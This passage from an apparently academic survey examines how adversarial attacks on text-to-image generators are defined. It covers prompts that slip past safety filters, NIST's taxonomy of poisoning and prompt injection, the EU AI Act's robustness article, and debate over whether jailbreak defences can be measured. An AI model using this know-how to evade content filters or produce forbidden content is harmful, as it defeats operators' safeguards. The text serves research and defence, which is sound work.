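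For classifiers, a targeted attack is a harder kind of untargeted attack, but the survey uses the two terms for different failures. An untargeted attack succeeds when the generator stops drawing what the clean prompt asks for. In a targeted attack, the generator draws what the attacker wants and the safeguards fail to stop it. A 90% success rate for "targeted attacks" may therefore mean that the generator follows instructions very well.

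NIST's taxonomy uses "targeted" in yet another sense. In targeted poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model fails on a few chosen inputs. The target here is an input, whereas in all the other uses it is something about the output.

### Safety filters as classifiers

Many safeguards are filters that check the prompt or the finished picture. Such a filter is a classifier f with two labels, "allow" and "block". If a service forbids pictures of company logos, a clean input x is a prompt for a logo, which the filter correctly blocks. An adversarial example is a nearby prompt x′ that the filter allows, although it is still a prompt for the logo.

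Every part of the original definition applies here. The input space is the set of texts or images, closeness is a distance between two of them, and the output test compares two labels. The correct label stays the same because the service's rules still forbid x′. This is also the oldest problem in the field, since the spammer Dalvi and colleagues described was trying to get a message past this kind of classifier.

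Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that published attacks have evaded such filters.

The definition fits only safeguards that return a verdict. Zhang, Hu and colleagues distinguish external safeguards, which check or correct a prompt before it reaches the generator, from internal ones, which change the generator's parameters or features so that it no longer draws the forbidden content. A safeguard that corrects prompts outputs text, and a generator with an internal safeguard still outputs images, so anyone testing either has to decide what counts as a failure, as with any other generator.

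An attack on a service must get a prompt x′ past the prompt filter and produce a picture, G(x′, z), that shows the forbidden content. If a second filter checks pictures, G(x′, z) must get past that too. The attacker can't set the picture's pixels directly and, on most services, can't choose z. An adversarial example for the prompt filter may therefore produce a picture that the operator wouldn't object to.

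### Two official descriptions

The NIST taxonomy of March 2025 covers predictive AI, which assigns labels or estimates numbers, separately from generative AI, which produces content. For each type, NIST sorts attacks by what they damage, such as availability or integrity. Availability means that other users can still get timely service, and integrity means that the system does what it is meant to do.

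| Type of violation | Attacks on predictive AI | Attacks on generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Data, clean-label and model poisoning; energy-latency attacks | Data poisoning; direct and indirect prompt injection |
| Integrity | Evasion; black-box evasion; clean-label, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning; clean-label backdoors | Data, targeted and backdoor poisoning; direct and indirect prompt injection; misaligned outputs |
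| Privacy | Model extraction; data reconstruction; membership and property inference | Direct and indirect prompt injection; backdoor poisoning; membership inference; extraction of prompts and data; training data attacks; leaks from user interactions; compromise of connected resources |
| Misuse | – | Prompt injection |
| Supply chain | Model poisoning | Model poisoning |

Poisoning means tampering with the training data or the model itself. Prompt injection gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in material the model reads, such as a web page. Evasion is NIST's name for an attack that uses adversarial examples, and it appears only in the predictive column. NIST announced in June 2025 that the page where this index begins contains an error, but the introduction divides the attacks the same way.

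A text-to-image service with a filter belongs in both columns. Fooling the filter is evasion, while using the service to make forbidden pictures is a misuse violation, a category that predictive AI doesn't have. Du and colleagues' missing salmon has no obvious place in the table. It most resembles evasion, but the system that fails is a generator.

NIST describes adversarial examples as samples that are similar to the original, "e.g., according to certain distance metrics", but change the model's predictions to ones the attacker chooses. NIST doesn't specify a particular norm for measuring that similarity.

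The European Union's AI Act does not require an adversarial example to be close to an original input. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the measures must address "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article calls adversarial examples or model evasion. This definition therefore includes inputs far from any original, such as the audio that Carlini and Wagner would not count as an adversarial example because it resembles no recording.

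The Act defines an attack by whether the model makes a mistake, whereas NIST defines it by whether the prediction changes. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also refers to unintended changes in a model's outputs, and divides their causes into adversarial and non-adversarial ones. The difference between a mistake and a change matters for a prompt like "a photo of a bat and a ball", where the picture can change and the model may still be right. Under the Act's wording, somebody would have to establish what the correct picture was before calling the change a mistake. Article 15 doesn't explain how to do this for a system that produces content.

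The article also separately covers errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise without an attacker. The random typing errors that ProTIP tests would seem to belong there, while a typing error that someone searched for would belong under cybersecurity, even if the two prompts were identical.

### Whether the newer problems can be solved

Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr regard the loss of a clear definition as a serious setback. Their paper *Position* first appeared in 2025 under a title about adversarial problems getting harder to solve and evaluate. The 2026 version has a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The paper is mainly about language models, but much of its argument also applies to image generators.

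Attacks on classifiers are required to stay close to an original input x because the right answer depends on the input. A rule that a model must never produce certain content applies whatever the input, so there is no natural x to stay close to, and researchers usually allow any prompt. This admits trivial attacks, such as asking a model to repeat a harmful text that the user has supplied. RIATIG's lower limit is meant to exclude one trivial attack, typing the plain prompt, but nothing in the problem determines the threshold η that it needs.

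The search is also harder. On images, automatic attacks that follow the gradient outperform people. On language models, Rando and colleagues say, people still find attacks that automatic searches miss, so a failed search is even weaker evidence of safety than it was for classifiers. Mathematical guarantees relied on a fixed set of perturbations, which defenders no longer have. Rando and colleagues include external filters among the defences whose security nobody can quantify. Even if the filter is an ordinary classifier, "harmful" has no formal definition, so people can disagree about the correct label for an input, which they seldom do with a handwritten 3.

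Evaluation then depends on a judge, usually another language model, which has the weaknesses that SAGE's judges showed on images. Rando and colleagues add that a defence can score almost perfectly if it uses a filter similar to the judge, because the filter blocks whatever the judge would have marked as harmful and both miss the same harmful outputs. Companies also update their models without notice, so a second team may be unable to repeat the first team's test.

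They see the same change in problems without adversarial inputs. "Unlearning" once meant making a model indistinguishable from one never trained on a particular data point, and exact solutions exist for that problem. For generative models, it now means removing knowledge of a whole subject, such as the Harry Potter books, which a model can also learn about from reviews and encyclopaedia articles.

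Rando and colleagues somewhat overrate the old problem. They call resistance to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Tramèr's own earlier work on digits shows that it isn't even necessary when the budget is large, because a classifier that correctly changes its label when a 3 is altered into a 5 fails the test. The old problem was well specified in the sense that two teams could run the same test and compare numbers. Rando and colleagues also concede that it remains largely unsolved after a decade, so the clear definition made the lack of a solution visible but didn't lead to one.

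They give the best reply themselves. Small perturbations were a simplified version of real attacks. Researchers studied them because they were challenging enough to drive progress and because a system that is robust in the real world would have to resist them. On this view, the new problems are harder because they are the real ones, and the field could have invented bounded versions for language models but chose not to. This is persuasive about what matters for security, but it doesn't answer the complaint about measurement, since researchers may still be unable to tell whether a defence has helped with an important problem.

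Rando and colleagues respond that a paper demonstrating a real and immediate danger can be useful even if "harm" stays vague, but a paper aiming at scientific understanding should pick a narrow problem with a formal definition. Zhuang and colleagues' attack, which adds a five-character suffix to the prompt, roughly fits that description, and other researchers could rerun it and compare their own attacks with it. Even so, in the comparison by Xia and colleagues, different measures gave conflicting results on whether the pictures had changed, because the limit on the suffix restricts what the attacker may type without defining what counts as a changed picture.
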